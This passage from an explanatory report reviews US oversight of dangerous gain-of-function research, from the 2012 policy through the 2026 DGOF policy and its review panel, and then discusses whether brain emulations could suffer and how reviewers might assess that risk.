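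The older policies seem to have stayed in force because the policy meant to replace them never came into operation. In January 2026, GAO still listed the DURC policies and the 2017 guidance among the federal rules in place. An NIH-funded scientist was therefore subject to the suspension, those older policies and separate regulations such as the select agent rules. The requirements were less clear outside NIH. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of May 9, 2025, no other agency had told its grantees how to apply the order.

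Institutions used their existing procedures to identify DGOF research. The University of Michigan (2025) asked faculty whose research might be DGOF to complete its DURC-PEPP self-assessment or contact biosafety staff by June 25. The university was therefore using a form designed for the earlier categories to help enforce a different definition, which did not depend on a list.

The suspension covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. This is the clearest evidence of what dropping the 2024 policy's Category 1 list could do, because that list had left out the tuberculosis bacterium. Some scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. But drug-resistant tuberculosis is a serious disease, and some of these experiments may have deserved a closer look. The suspension allowed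 no exceptions, so it could not separate those experiments from the rest.

### What the 2026 policy covers

OSTP's 120-day deadline passed on September 2, 2025. The replacement policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months later, and the White House released it on July 28.

| Policy | What brings a project into review | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 agents, one of seven effects and a risk of misuse | Funding agency |
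| 2014 | The same | Institution, then funding agency |
| 2017 | Likely creation, transfer or use of an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Funding department |
| 2024 | About 90 agents and nine outcomes, or a description of a PEPP | Institution and funding agency; also the department for Category 2 |
| 2026 | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes and possible serious harm to society | Institution, then the ITPRB; funding agency decides |

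Under the 2026 policy, which ASPR publishes, "biological agent" covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or other living things. It even includes microbes that spoil food or damage equipment. The seven outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making it resistant to drugs or other useful treatments, or harder to detect
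- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues it affects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first outcome includes creating "mirror organisms", microbes built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those of natural life. In theory, they could threaten all life on Earth. They are the best example of what the broader approach can catch, because no one has made one and so a list of known agents could hardly have included them.

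Research is DGOF if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. Federal agencies may not fund it. Research is potential DGOF if it "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes and could have the same consequences. Agencies may fund it after the ITPRB has reviewed it to make sure it is not DGOF.

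Whether research is banned or reviewed therefore depends on what counts as "substantial", which the policy does not define. It defines having "the potential" for an outcome only by reusing the 2024 policy's test of a "non-trivial likelihood". As a hypothetical example, a 60% chance of making a virus more transmissible is surely substantial, and a 2% chance may be only a potential, but the policy does not make clear how to treat a 15% chance.

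The policy does improve on the order by explaining that serious consequences are substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. An "information hazard" can also count, so the old DURC concern about dangerous knowledge survives, though no longer as a separate category.

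Under a footnote, the benefit of research that would help to develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, "should be weighed" against the possible harm. If this weighing affects whether the work is DGOF, a scientist cannot classify an experiment from its dangers alone. Huxiu reports that scientists found this wording too broad for them to know in advance whether an experiment would break the rules.

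The policy also restricts "international research of concern". Agencies may not fund any life sciences research that takes place in a country of concern, or that an institution or individual of concern conducts abroad. If research in another country could pose a threat, the agency must assess the risk and whether local oversight is good enough.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves one of these foreign entities. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will set up a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology. A brain emulation would not trigger the ban, because it involves no biological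 agent.

### How review works now

Before applying for federal money, principal investigators must decide whether their research is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to the answer in writing. All life sciences proposals need this attestation, which is an important change because even a "no" is now a signed statement. A laboratory applying for money to map a mouse brain would presumably have to attest that it was not doing DGOF research.

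The institution then attests that the investigator's determination is correct. It must also appoint an official contact for DGOF research, who certifies that applications are accurate and truthful. If the work may be in scope, the investigator and the IRE write an initial risk-benefit analysis before they submit the proposal. They write a full assessment and a mitigation plan only if the agency is considering the proposal for funding. The IRE still needs at least five members. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include people from the local community.

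The funding agency checks the attestations, looks for problems that the institution missed, and sends potential DGOF research to the ITPRB. The ITPRB is a single panel for the whole government, whereas the 2024 policy relied on panels at separate agencies and departments. Its members are to include officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable" and must report publicly on its recommendations each year.

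The ITPRB's independence is doubtful. The funding agencies set it up, some members will be government officials, and the agency that wants to fund a project still makes the decision. Reason (2025) had criticized the 2024 policy for letting agencies such as NIH decide which experiments qualified for tougher scrutiny, and argued that truly independent oversight would need an act of Congress. The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill, would create a board by law. The ITPRB rests on policy alone, so a later administration could abolish it as easily as this one replaced the 2024 system. Still, one panel reviewing every agency's cases should be more consistent than many separate ones.

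The ITPRB may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. If it audited the full 25%, a scientist who filed one a year for four years would have a 68% chance of being audited at least once (1 − 0.75⁴). But there is no minimum, and the number of life sciences proposals is very large. If the auditors work only from the proposals, they could correct a bad judgment about an experiment but would not find an experiment that the scientist had left out.

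Investigators must keep checking for DGOF research after the work begins. If a project may have become DGOF research, they must halt it immediately and notify the IRE, the institution's contact and the funding agency within 24 hours. An investigator or institution that fails to "recognize and report" unexpected DGOF research can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for more life sciences funding for up to five years. Penalizing a failure to recognize such research gives scientists a reason to be vigilant, but also a reason to avoid any experiment that someone might later classify as DGOF research.

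False attestations may be even more expensive. Agencies must add a term to every life sciences award that makes compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions. The wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which people who knowingly obtain federal money through false statements can owe three times the government's loss.

Under the 2024 policy, an emergency could justify skipping review, but it no longer can. An agency can now ask the ITPRB for an expedited review, within 30 days, if the research is necessary in a declared health or agricultural emergency or critical to national security. The potential benefits must also exceed the risks.

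### The change in the mitigation plan

Under the 2024 policy, the plan was a way to do a risky experiment more safely. Under the 2026 policy, the plan must include changes to the experiment that *ensure* that no DGOF research takes place, so such research is no longer acceptable no matter how good the containment is.

In the earlier influenza example, the imaginary panel let the virologist go on to the riskier virus if results from one that could not reproduce justified it. Under the 2026 policy, the ITPRB would first ask whether the chance of a dangerous virus arising was substantial. If it was, and the harm could be serious enough, no agency could fund the experiment. If the chance was smaller, her plan would have to keep the dangerous virus from arising, perhaps by using only the virus that cannot reproduce. Arguing that this would leave her second question unanswered might no longer help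 her.

The policy is inconsistent about this. According to its definitions section, a mitigation plan is not a way to allow DGOF *or potential DGOF* research. Elsewhere, it describes how agencies may fund potential DGOF research and how the IRE should then supervise it under the plan. Most likely, a project is meant to enter review as potential DGOF research and leave it redesigned, with the danger removed. If so, the ITPRB has to be confident that a redesign will work before anyone has tried it.

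A reviewer of brain emulations would face the same choice. A plan modeled on the 2024 policy might limit how long a possibly sentient model runs, while one modeled on the 2026 policy would have to ensure that the model could not suffer.

### Supporters and critics

The government presents the policy as simpler and stricter than what came before. ASPR describes it as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. In a statement from HHS, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. welcomed "clear, enforceable safeguards" in place of weak oversight. NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya stressed that most biomedical research does not create extraordinary risks. HHS defended the change from basing oversight on "a limited list of pathogens" to basing it on the possible consequences of research.

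Critics dispute that the new policy is clear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 policy an A minus, thought agencies could apply the new one in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive. His view carries weight because he has argued for tighter controls for years. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, went further and said she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. The wording gives some support to her concern about the effect, though not to her claim about the motive, because it combines an unclear boundary with heavy penalties for crossing it.

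The American Society for Microbiology objected to the ban itself, warning that shutting down such broad categories of research would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. The evidence that this research helps with outbreaks is mixed. GAO found that gain-of-function research of concern had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

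A critic in Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap the new panel fills and who will choose its members. The panel arguably fills a gap by taking the assessment of dangerous proposals away from the agency that wants to fund them. The policy lists the expertise the panel needs and requires the panel to name its members, but it does not say how the agencies should select them.

### Missing guidance

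The agencies could resolve much of this uncertainty by explaining how they will apply the policy. They had until about October 18, 2026, to set up the ITPRB and until November 17 to issue guidance. They do not appear to have announced either by late November. Harvard Medical School, whose latest listed regulatory change was an NIH notice of November 16, was still advising institutions to watch for guidance. On November 13, NIH published instructions for a different policy, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which OSTP had to revise under the same executive order.

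The guidance is late under section 4 of the policy, which allows agencies 120 days, but not under section 1, which allows 180 days, or until January 16, 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. By January 16, institutions must also set up an IRE, appoint their contact for DGOF research and start annual training, and agencies must add the new terms to their awards.

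The delay matters most to scientists whose projects NIH flagged as potential DGOF research and paused in 2025. NIH is keeping those projects on hold until the guidance and the review panel both exist, although the policy would allow it to fund some of them.

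## How well has dual-use review worked in practice?

Nobody can yet say whether dual-use review has prevented a disaster. Very few projects reached the highest level of review, and every one that did was either changed or left unfunded. Most of the evidence concerns the DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 and the 2017 framework, because the 2024 policy hardly operated and the 2026 policy is too new to have produced much.

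### Four referrals

The 2017 framework relied on HHS agencies to refer proposals to a department-level group. By September 2022 the group had received three, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). All three involved influenza and came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the NIH institute most involved in this research. Two were bird flu projects from 2013 that had fallen under the 2014 funding pause. The group reviewed them in 2018, and they continued with extra reporting requirements. The group judged the third acceptable with further precautions, but NIH funded it only after a revision removed the work with enhanced pathogens.

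GAO found that by July 2025 the total had risen to four projects. Researchers had modified three of these or dropped parts of them, and HHS did not fund the fourth. For two of the four, the group asked for changes that would increase the benefits and reduce the risks, though it agreed that no safer method could answer the same question.

Whether four is too few depends on how many projects NIH should have referred. NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 projects a year involving agents on the DURC list, but that figure is a poor comparison because it includes experiments that would not make an agent more dangerous. The 21 projects that NIH identified as having experiments covered by the 2014 pause are a better comparison. The 2025 suspension used a broader definition and covered 40 projects, so the number of cases clearly depends a great deal on the definition.

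The count also leaves out projects that changed before referral. If NIAID's internal committee thought a proposal needed department-level review, the researchers could accept that review, remove the risky work or submit a new proposal. A low count could therefore mean that the system missed dangerous research or that it discouraged researchers from pursuing it.

### The GAO and NSABB findings

In a 2023 audit, GAO compared the framework with five elements of effective oversight, which GAO had also used for nuclear safety and other fields. It interviewed ten experts and examined the files of the two bird flu projects. The framework fell short on two of the five elements, transparency and the ability to perform reviews.

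The department's group could review only what the funding agencies sent it, and the framework did not explain its test for referral, "reasonably anticipated". One expert said some people might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". HHS officials admitted that it was open to interpretation, while NIH officials considered the criteria clear. But NIAID had told its staff in its own written guidance to refer doubtful cases, so they had evidently needed more help than the framework gave.

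HHS did not disclose who belonged to the group or how it applied its criteria, so GAO could not judge whether the members had the right expertise. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations on these two problems and had not carried them out by December 2025. The 2024 policy's definition of the disputed phrase never came into use.

GAO reported again in January 2026 and found that HHS agencies' procedures for assessing risk were consistent with federal biosafety guidance, but it did not check whether the agencies followed those procedures.

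NSABB reviewed both systems at about the same time. Its *Meeting Minutes* (2023) list 13 draft findings, which the board approved on January 27 with minor changes, according to Dev's *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*. The board found that the DURC policies appeared to have achieved their original purpose, but only for a small fraction of life sciences research. It also thought the department's group appeared to have the right expertise, a point on which GAO had reached no conclusion.

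NSABB was more critical of the 2017 framework's scope. The framework concentrated on pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so it could miss a virus that was only moderately virulent but spread easily enough to kill a great many people. The board also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development, because an experiment's danger depends on what it might produce, whatever its purpose. But it advised against extending DURC review to computer modeling for now, which is the kind of work an emulation review would have to start with.

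### The experience of biosafety staff

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how staff understood the 2024 policy. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, for 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff, researchers and others. They recorded 18 discussions and sorted more than 200,000 words of transcript by theme. They invited people through professional networks, so the study has no response rate and cannot be used to estimate how common any opinion is. The policy was seven months from taking effect, so participants were mostly predicting problems.

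Most of the people who would have had to train everyone else on the policy supported its purpose, but many could not tell what it covered. One feared having to review routine experiments on all the *E. coli* on campus, although ordinary *E. coli* was not on the Category 1 list. Another complained that the policy was entirely about humans, which was true of Category 2 but not of Category 1. The training could have spread these misunderstandings.

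Participants also expected the workload to grow without extra money. One institution had about 200 existing protocols and did not know whether it would have to review them again. Another had stopped preparing until funding agencies explained what they wanted. Several predicted that institutions would apply the same rules differently. Some thought the policy would only look protective, and one compared it to "safety theater" at airports.

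*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a broader survey of 541 biosafety and biosecurity professionals, conducted in March and April 2024. It found that public institutions reviewed more experiments outside the DURC policy's requirements than for-profit companies did. Institutions with larger biosafety teams did more research and had more effective ways to report violations, such as anonymous hotlines. This does not show that hiring more biosafety staff improves reporting, since large institutions may simply have more resources of every kind.

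*Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper based on surveys, interviews and workshops, also describes implementation as uneven and highly dependent on an institution's resources. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, has asked NIH to set standards for the authority and funding of biosafety oversight, comparable to those for the boards that review research on human subjects. Its members would benefit from such standards, but the evidence supports the request, since a committee without enough staff cannot check much.

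All these studies rely on what staff report. A direct test of consistency would be to give the same proposals to several committees and compare their decisions.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

In 2014 NIH funded the EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. Some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers took spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight coronaviruses and inserted them into a bat virus called WIV1. The modified virus could infect human cells.

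The main dispute was about scope. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) reports that critics thought the 2014 pause should have covered the experiment and that HHS should later have reviewed it under the 2017 framework. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the change had not made it more transmissible. NIH officials told GAO that the grant fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected humans. They also said they had not expected the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people.

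These arguments are compatible, because infecting cells in a dish is different from infecting a person. But the lack of known human infections is a weak reason to skip review, because it would apply to almost any newly discovered animal virus, including one about to start a pandemic.

Self-identification worked at first. EcoHealth disclosed in its second-year progress report that researchers had made hybrid viruses, and NIH staff recognized a risk. For the third year, they added a grant condition requiring work to stop if a hybrid grew faster than its parent virus by a set amount. They chose growth as a warning sign because they had little data on how harmful or transmissible the viruses were.

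NIH did not send the project to the department for review, even after the 2017 framework made that possible, because it considered the project out of scope. That decision has been disputed. NIH later found that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored its partners, and ended that part of the award. The case does not settle where COVID-19 came from.

### The Boston University virus

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted results from a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. Federal select agent rules did not cover the hybrid because their list was too narrow. According to GAO, an official at a research institution had voluntarily told the government in April 2021 about planned experiments that could enhance the virus. In November 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) added hybrids that combine the COVID-19 virus with the original SARS virus to the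 list. The Boston hybrid contained no material from the original SARS virus, so it fell outside the new entry.

Another dispute was about whether the university should have told NIAID, its funder, about the experiments in advance. An NIAID official said that it had not done so. The university answered that it did not have to, because it had paid for these experiments itself and its biosafety committee had approved them.

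The two cases suggest different remedies. A clearer definition might have brought the EcoHealth experiments into review, but it would have made little difference in Boston unless the university had a duty to report work it funded itself.

### Who flags the work?

Many critics think scientists have too much control over whether anyone reviews their experiments. A written comment to NSABB (2023) argued that investigators should not make this decision, just as clinical researchers should not sit on the board that reviews their own study. Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that high-status investigators often resist safety requirements. One of their workshop participants predicted that investigators would become "wordsmiths" who describe their experiments in ways that avoid review.

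Defenders reply that investigators know their experiments best, and that no outside committee could study every protocol in biology. Kari Debbink, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, told NSABB that virologists understand the risks and take them seriously. The voluntary report to the government in 2021 supports her view. But an honest scientist can still underestimate the danger of a favorite project, which is the argument for random audits like those the 2026 policy allows.

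However, self-identification does not explain the low number of referrals under the 2017 framework, because NIAID program officers and an internal committee screened proposals and decided which to refer. The staff still relied on what investigators had written in those proposals, but NSABB complained that the framework gave investigators and institutions too small a role.

### Vague thresholds

Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported a disagreement over NSABB's proposal to review work that could reasonably be expected to produce a dangerous pathogen, even if the original microbe was harmless. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed the focus on outcomes. The virologist Angela Rasmussen asked who would decide what was reasonable, and whether the rule would affect a few more studies or "basically every virology study".

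Defenders of flexible wording say that science changes too quickly for a fixed list. Some of the Reno participants agreed, noting that people may assume anything missing from a list is safe. As a compromise, one suggested that reviewers attach levels of confidence to their judgments, as intelligence agencies do. Reviewers would still disagree, but they could see whether they disagreed about the probability of an outcome or about how much risk to accept.

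### Funders and independent review

NIAID decided which proposals to refer to the department for review. It also made the final funding decision, because the department's recommendations were not binding. An agency that wants a project to go ahead has a reason to decide that the project needs no further review.

There is little evidence of actual bias. GAO described NIAID's internal screening in some detail and did not list a lack of independence among the framework's shortcomings. In the two projects GAO examined, NIAID had added grant terms consistent with the department's recommendations. This is reassuring about those two projects but does not show whether NIAID should have referred others.

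Some people who know the system well want oversight to be more independent. In October 2023, Gerald Parker, who chaired NSABB during its review that year, recommended in testimony to Congress that the government analyze options for independent oversight (Parker, 2023). He also co-authored *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that proposes an independent US authority as part of an ideal system for managing biological risks. The Risky Research Review Act, introduced in both the Senate and the House, would create an independent board.

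An independent authority would have no stake in the science it judged, and a single body might apply the rules more consistently. But it could review only the projects sent to it, so it would need the power to search for cases or audit negative answers. It would also need people who understand laboratory work. The Reno participants complained that policymakers already relied too much on theoretical experts, and moving decisions further from laboratories could make this worse.

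### Secrecy and delay

Secrecy makes every other weakness harder to assess. HHS officials told GAO that they kept reviewers' names private because staff had received threats, and that confidentiality also protected intellectual property and allowed frank discussion. These reasons justify withholding names and some technical details, but not the reviewers' qualifications, the number of rejected projects or a general explanation of how the group applies its criteria. More openness is possible, since NIH has required institutions it funds for certain genetic research to publish the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings since June 2025.

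According to Pandora Report (2024), congressional investigators looking into mpox research were first told that NIAID had never approved moving genes from the deadlier type of the virus into the milder one. NIAID later revealed that its biosafety committee had in 2015 approved a project that included such transfers. HHS said that the researchers never carried out the experiment. Even if that is right, the changing account made the review harder to trust.

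Scientists also worry about delays to harmless or urgent work. Jeremy Kamil, a virologist at Louisiana State University, warned NSABB that new rules could slow the development of antiviral drugs. Similarly, if CDC had added the COVID-19 virus to the select agent list during the pandemic, it would have regulated more research, but laboratories would have had to report every patient sample in which they found the virus. By law, CDC could grant exemptions for no more than 60 days.

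NSABB proposed a fast process for urgent research, which would at least avoid a choice between full review and none. GAO's audits give no average duration for ordinary reviews, so it is hard to tell how long they take. The two bird flu projects waited years, but the general funding pause caused most of that delay.

### Why is prevention so hard to prove?

For its 2026 report, GAO examined literature and interviewed eight experts. None of the literature identified an accident or outbreak that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research of concern, and seven of the experts could not identify one either. The eighth thought such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". Even if no such accident has ever happened, that would be only weak evidence that review works.

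Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 dangerous projects are under way at any time and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. Without review, the chance of ten years with no accident is about 82% (0.999²⁰⁰). If review halves the risk, the chance rises to about 90%. An accident-free decade is only about 1.1 times as likely if review works, so it is weak evidence that review works, even though halving the risk of a pandemic would be an enormous benefit.

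Better records of small accidents would help, since they are more common than disasters. But the Congressional Research Service notes that no single repository collects these records, and some never leave the institution where the accident happened. It also reports that some researchers doubt anyone can reliably compare the risks and benefits of these experiments with so little data, while others point out that people in other fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data.

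The second view is more practical, because funders have to decide somehow. They can also test parts of the system without waiting for a disaster, for example by running random audits and publishing the results. Such tests would be even more important for brain emulation, because reviewers might not be able to tell whether the harm they were trying to prevent had already happened.

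## Could an emulation suffer, and how would reviewers judge the risk?

Philosophers disagree about whether an accurate emulation would feel pain. Some think copying the pattern of cause and effect among the neurons is enough, while others think suffering requires a living body or a particular kind of hardware. No experiment can currently settle the question, so a reviewer would have to judge the risk from the design of the model and the researchers' plans for it.

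Suffering requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) distinguishes sentience from consciousness, which is the capacity for experiences of any kind. In principle, a system could consciously see colors but have no experiences that feel good or bad.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

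The best-known argument that an accurate emulation would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he imagines tiny devices that replace a person's neurons one by one. Each device learns what its neuron does and then takes over, exchanging the same signals with its neighbors. The person's behavior never changes, so the entirely artificial system at the end still says it is conscious.

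Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that consciousness would vanish suddenly partway through the process, because a single neuron or some even smaller part would then determine whether someone was conscious. If consciousness faded gradually, someone halfway through might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the world looked as colorful as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that a person whose mind was working normally could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that consciousness would most likely survive the whole process, which means that it depends on how a system is organized and not on what it is made of. He thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness, just as a simulated computer really is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm is not wet.

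The argument shows that the alternatives are strange, not that they are impossible. Some people with brain damage are blind and sincerely deny it, although their brains, unlike the one in the thought experiment, are not working normally. The argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. It concerns perfect copies, so it is little help in judging a model that reproduces most of the brain inaccurately.

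Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend a stricter version of functionalism. They think a conscious machine's internal states must be real physical distinctions that affect what it does, and must respond to interference as the brain's states would. Producing the right output for every input is not enough, they argue, because an enormous lookup table could do that without any brain-like process inside. If consciousness depends on this kind of organization, any simulation that has it is conscious. Kanai and Ma do not claim that any present system qualifies, but they think anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious should be able to name the structure it lacks.

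### Objections from biology and physics

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He notes that brains may depend on processes that digital computers can only approximate, such as continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that diffuse between cells. Timing is another difference, since an algorithm fixes the order of its steps but not how long each one takes. Seth does not rule out artificial consciousness and thinks it becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. But he suspects that a conscious machine would have to be closer to biology than ordinary digital computing allows, and an emulation on a standard processor might not be close enough.

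As Chomanski (2022) explains in *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum raises a related doubt, that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation would have to copy the brain at a finer scale than whole neurons, which goes beyond most proposals.

Integrated information theory leads to a different objection. It holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a single whole, so the computer matters, not the program it runs. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the machine. They suspect that a computer running a perfect brain simulation would amount to many tiny systems, each with very little consciousness, because each component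 in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a worked example by Findlay and colleagues in which a standard computer simulates a small integrated system, but its causal structure differs fundamentally from that system's.

The theory does allow for artificial consciousness. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its physical causal structure were very similar to ours. Moving an emulation from an ordinary processor to a chip with circuits physically wired like neurons might therefore make it conscious, even if its behavior did not change. A reviewer who took the theory seriously would have to consider the hardware as well as the model.

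Specialists are divided, but more accept the possibility of machine consciousness than reject it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward consciousness in future AI systems, while 22% rejected it or leaned against it. In a separate survey of consciousness scientists, 67% thought machines could be conscious and 12% thought they could not. Neither question was specifically about emulations, but the results suggest that a review committee should not dismiss the possibility just because one of its members finds it absurd.

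### Sandberg's principle of analogy

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg suggests judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, without first settling whether emulations can suffer. People should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly, as he is quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* By this reasoning, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail is cruel if pinching a real mouse's tail is.

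In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said people would probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so he favored a "better safe than sorry" strategy. Researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the systems that produce pain. Under his principle, which doesn't depend on a claim that emulations are sentient, researchers who want to treat an emulation worse than the animal it copies would have to justify the difference.

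The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes a similar approach to sentience in general. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026), he favors protecting "sentience candidates", beings for which there is credible scientific evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience, even without proof. Birch's test requires some evidence about the being itself, whereas Sandberg's presumption rests on the emulation being a copy.

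Precaution could do harm if the emulation feels nothing. Some people hope that virtual animals will replace live ones in medical research, so a rule that made emulation studies too difficult could lead to more experiments on real mice. The principle also gives an emulation only as much protection as the original animal gets. For flies this is very little, since the US Public Health Service's policy on laboratory animals covers only vertebrates. The rules for live mice also offer no guidance on copying an emulation a thousand times or restarting it from a saved state, because nobody can do either to a live mouse.

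### A fly that cannot learn and a mouse that can

Eon Systems' virtual fly is an existing test case. Andregg (2026) announced it in March in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calling it a real uploaded animal and saying that nobody knows what its experience is. He promised it a rich environment, "not just a test box". He also listed Sandberg among the company's advisers. The model's connection strengths never change, so the fly cannot form long-term memories.

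Applying Sandberg's principle, a reviewer would start with the living fly. The presumption that the model could suffer is weak, because scientists disagree about whether insects feel pain and the model leaves out much of the fly's biology. Because its connections are fixed, the model can't remember an injury or learn to dread the next one. But people with severe amnesia still feel pain, so the model might still suffer at the time of the injury. The risk seems low, and a reviewer could reasonably ask only for precautions that take little effort, such as not simulating injuries without a scientific reason.

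Suppose researchers had an accurate model of a whole mouse brain, with a virtual body and connections that change with experience. Nobody has built one. The researchers want to give the model simulated electric shocks in one corner of its cage until it learns to stay away.

Few scientists doubt that mice feel pain, and this model would have far more of the features that might matter for suffering. Under the principle, the researchers would have to treat the experiment much like one on live mice. They would have to justify the shocks, use as few as possible and provide pain relief where they could. A virtual painkiller would work only if the model included the circuits that real painkillers act on.

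A model that can learn could also develop a lasting fear, which every copy of the trained model would inherit. The researchers could remove the fear by restoring an earlier version, but that would not undo what the model had already felt. Tononi and Koch would probably expect this mouse to feel almost nothing on an ordinary computer. Sandberg recommends taking precautions in case they are wrong.

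### What could a reviewer examine?

The table is an illustration of what a committee might ask, not an existing standard.

| Feature | Question for the researchers | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Source species | How good is the evidence that the living animal can suffer? | Strong for mice, disputed for flies |
| Pain and reward circuits | Does the model include them, and will the experiment activate them? | Leaving them out lowers the risk of pain, but fear or distress may remain |
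| Fidelity | Which cell types and chemical signals does the model include, and does its activity match recordings? | A closer match strengthens the analogy with the animal |
| Plasticity | Do connections change with experience? | If so, distress could outlast the experiment |
| Embodiment | Does the model have a body, and can it escape what harms it? | A body adds sources of pain and hunger, but also ways to relieve them |
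| Hardware | Does the model run on ordinary processors or brain-like chips? | Brain-like chips raise the risk under integrated information theory |
| Running time | How long will it run, measured in the model's own time? | A model running at ten times natural speed could have ten hours of experience in one |
| Copies | How many runs will there be, including tests and failures? | More runs mean more potential harm |

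Leaving out pain circuits is the most direct precaution, but it has limits. In the Nautilus article *How Animal Suffering Can Ruin Lab Experiments*, a laboratory vet points out that research animals also face hunger, thirst, fear and frustration. Bradley and Saad add that disabling the pain center of an emulated human would probably impair how it functions. A team that wants to study painkillers also needs a model with pain circuits.

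A committee could check running time and the number of copies against computer logs, which it could not do for the other features. It could also limit both without knowing whether the model is sentient.

### Failed emulations

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that an inaccurate emulation could be a greater worry than an accurate one. In comments that Gizmodo reported, he compared the first conscious machines to infants with severe cognitive impairments. Such machines would experience their many deficits but would have no representative on an ethics committee.

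A mouse emulation that reproduces the nerve signals for injury but omits the circuits that normally dampen them might be in constant pain of a kind that no living mouse could feel. A modeling error could also destroy whatever makes sentience possible, and bad enough errors probably would. Poor fidelity therefore lowers the chance that an emulation suffers, but may make the suffering worse if it does. Chomanski describes a further worry, that researchers might not recognize such suffering and so would have no reason to stop it.

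Most versions of an emulation will probably fail in some way, because modelers have to repeatedly run a model, compare it with recordings and adjust it. A review that covered only the finished version could miss most of the time the emulation spends running. Some researchers also deliberately build distorted models to study disease. Bradley and Saad cite Jung and colleagues (2024), who simulated brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on living people, have no limitations.

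Failed human emulations would be even harder to deal with. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to care for. According to the passage that BioEdge quotes, if it would be wrong to shut them down, researchers might end up with many emulated "patients" that use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

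### Why behavior can mislead

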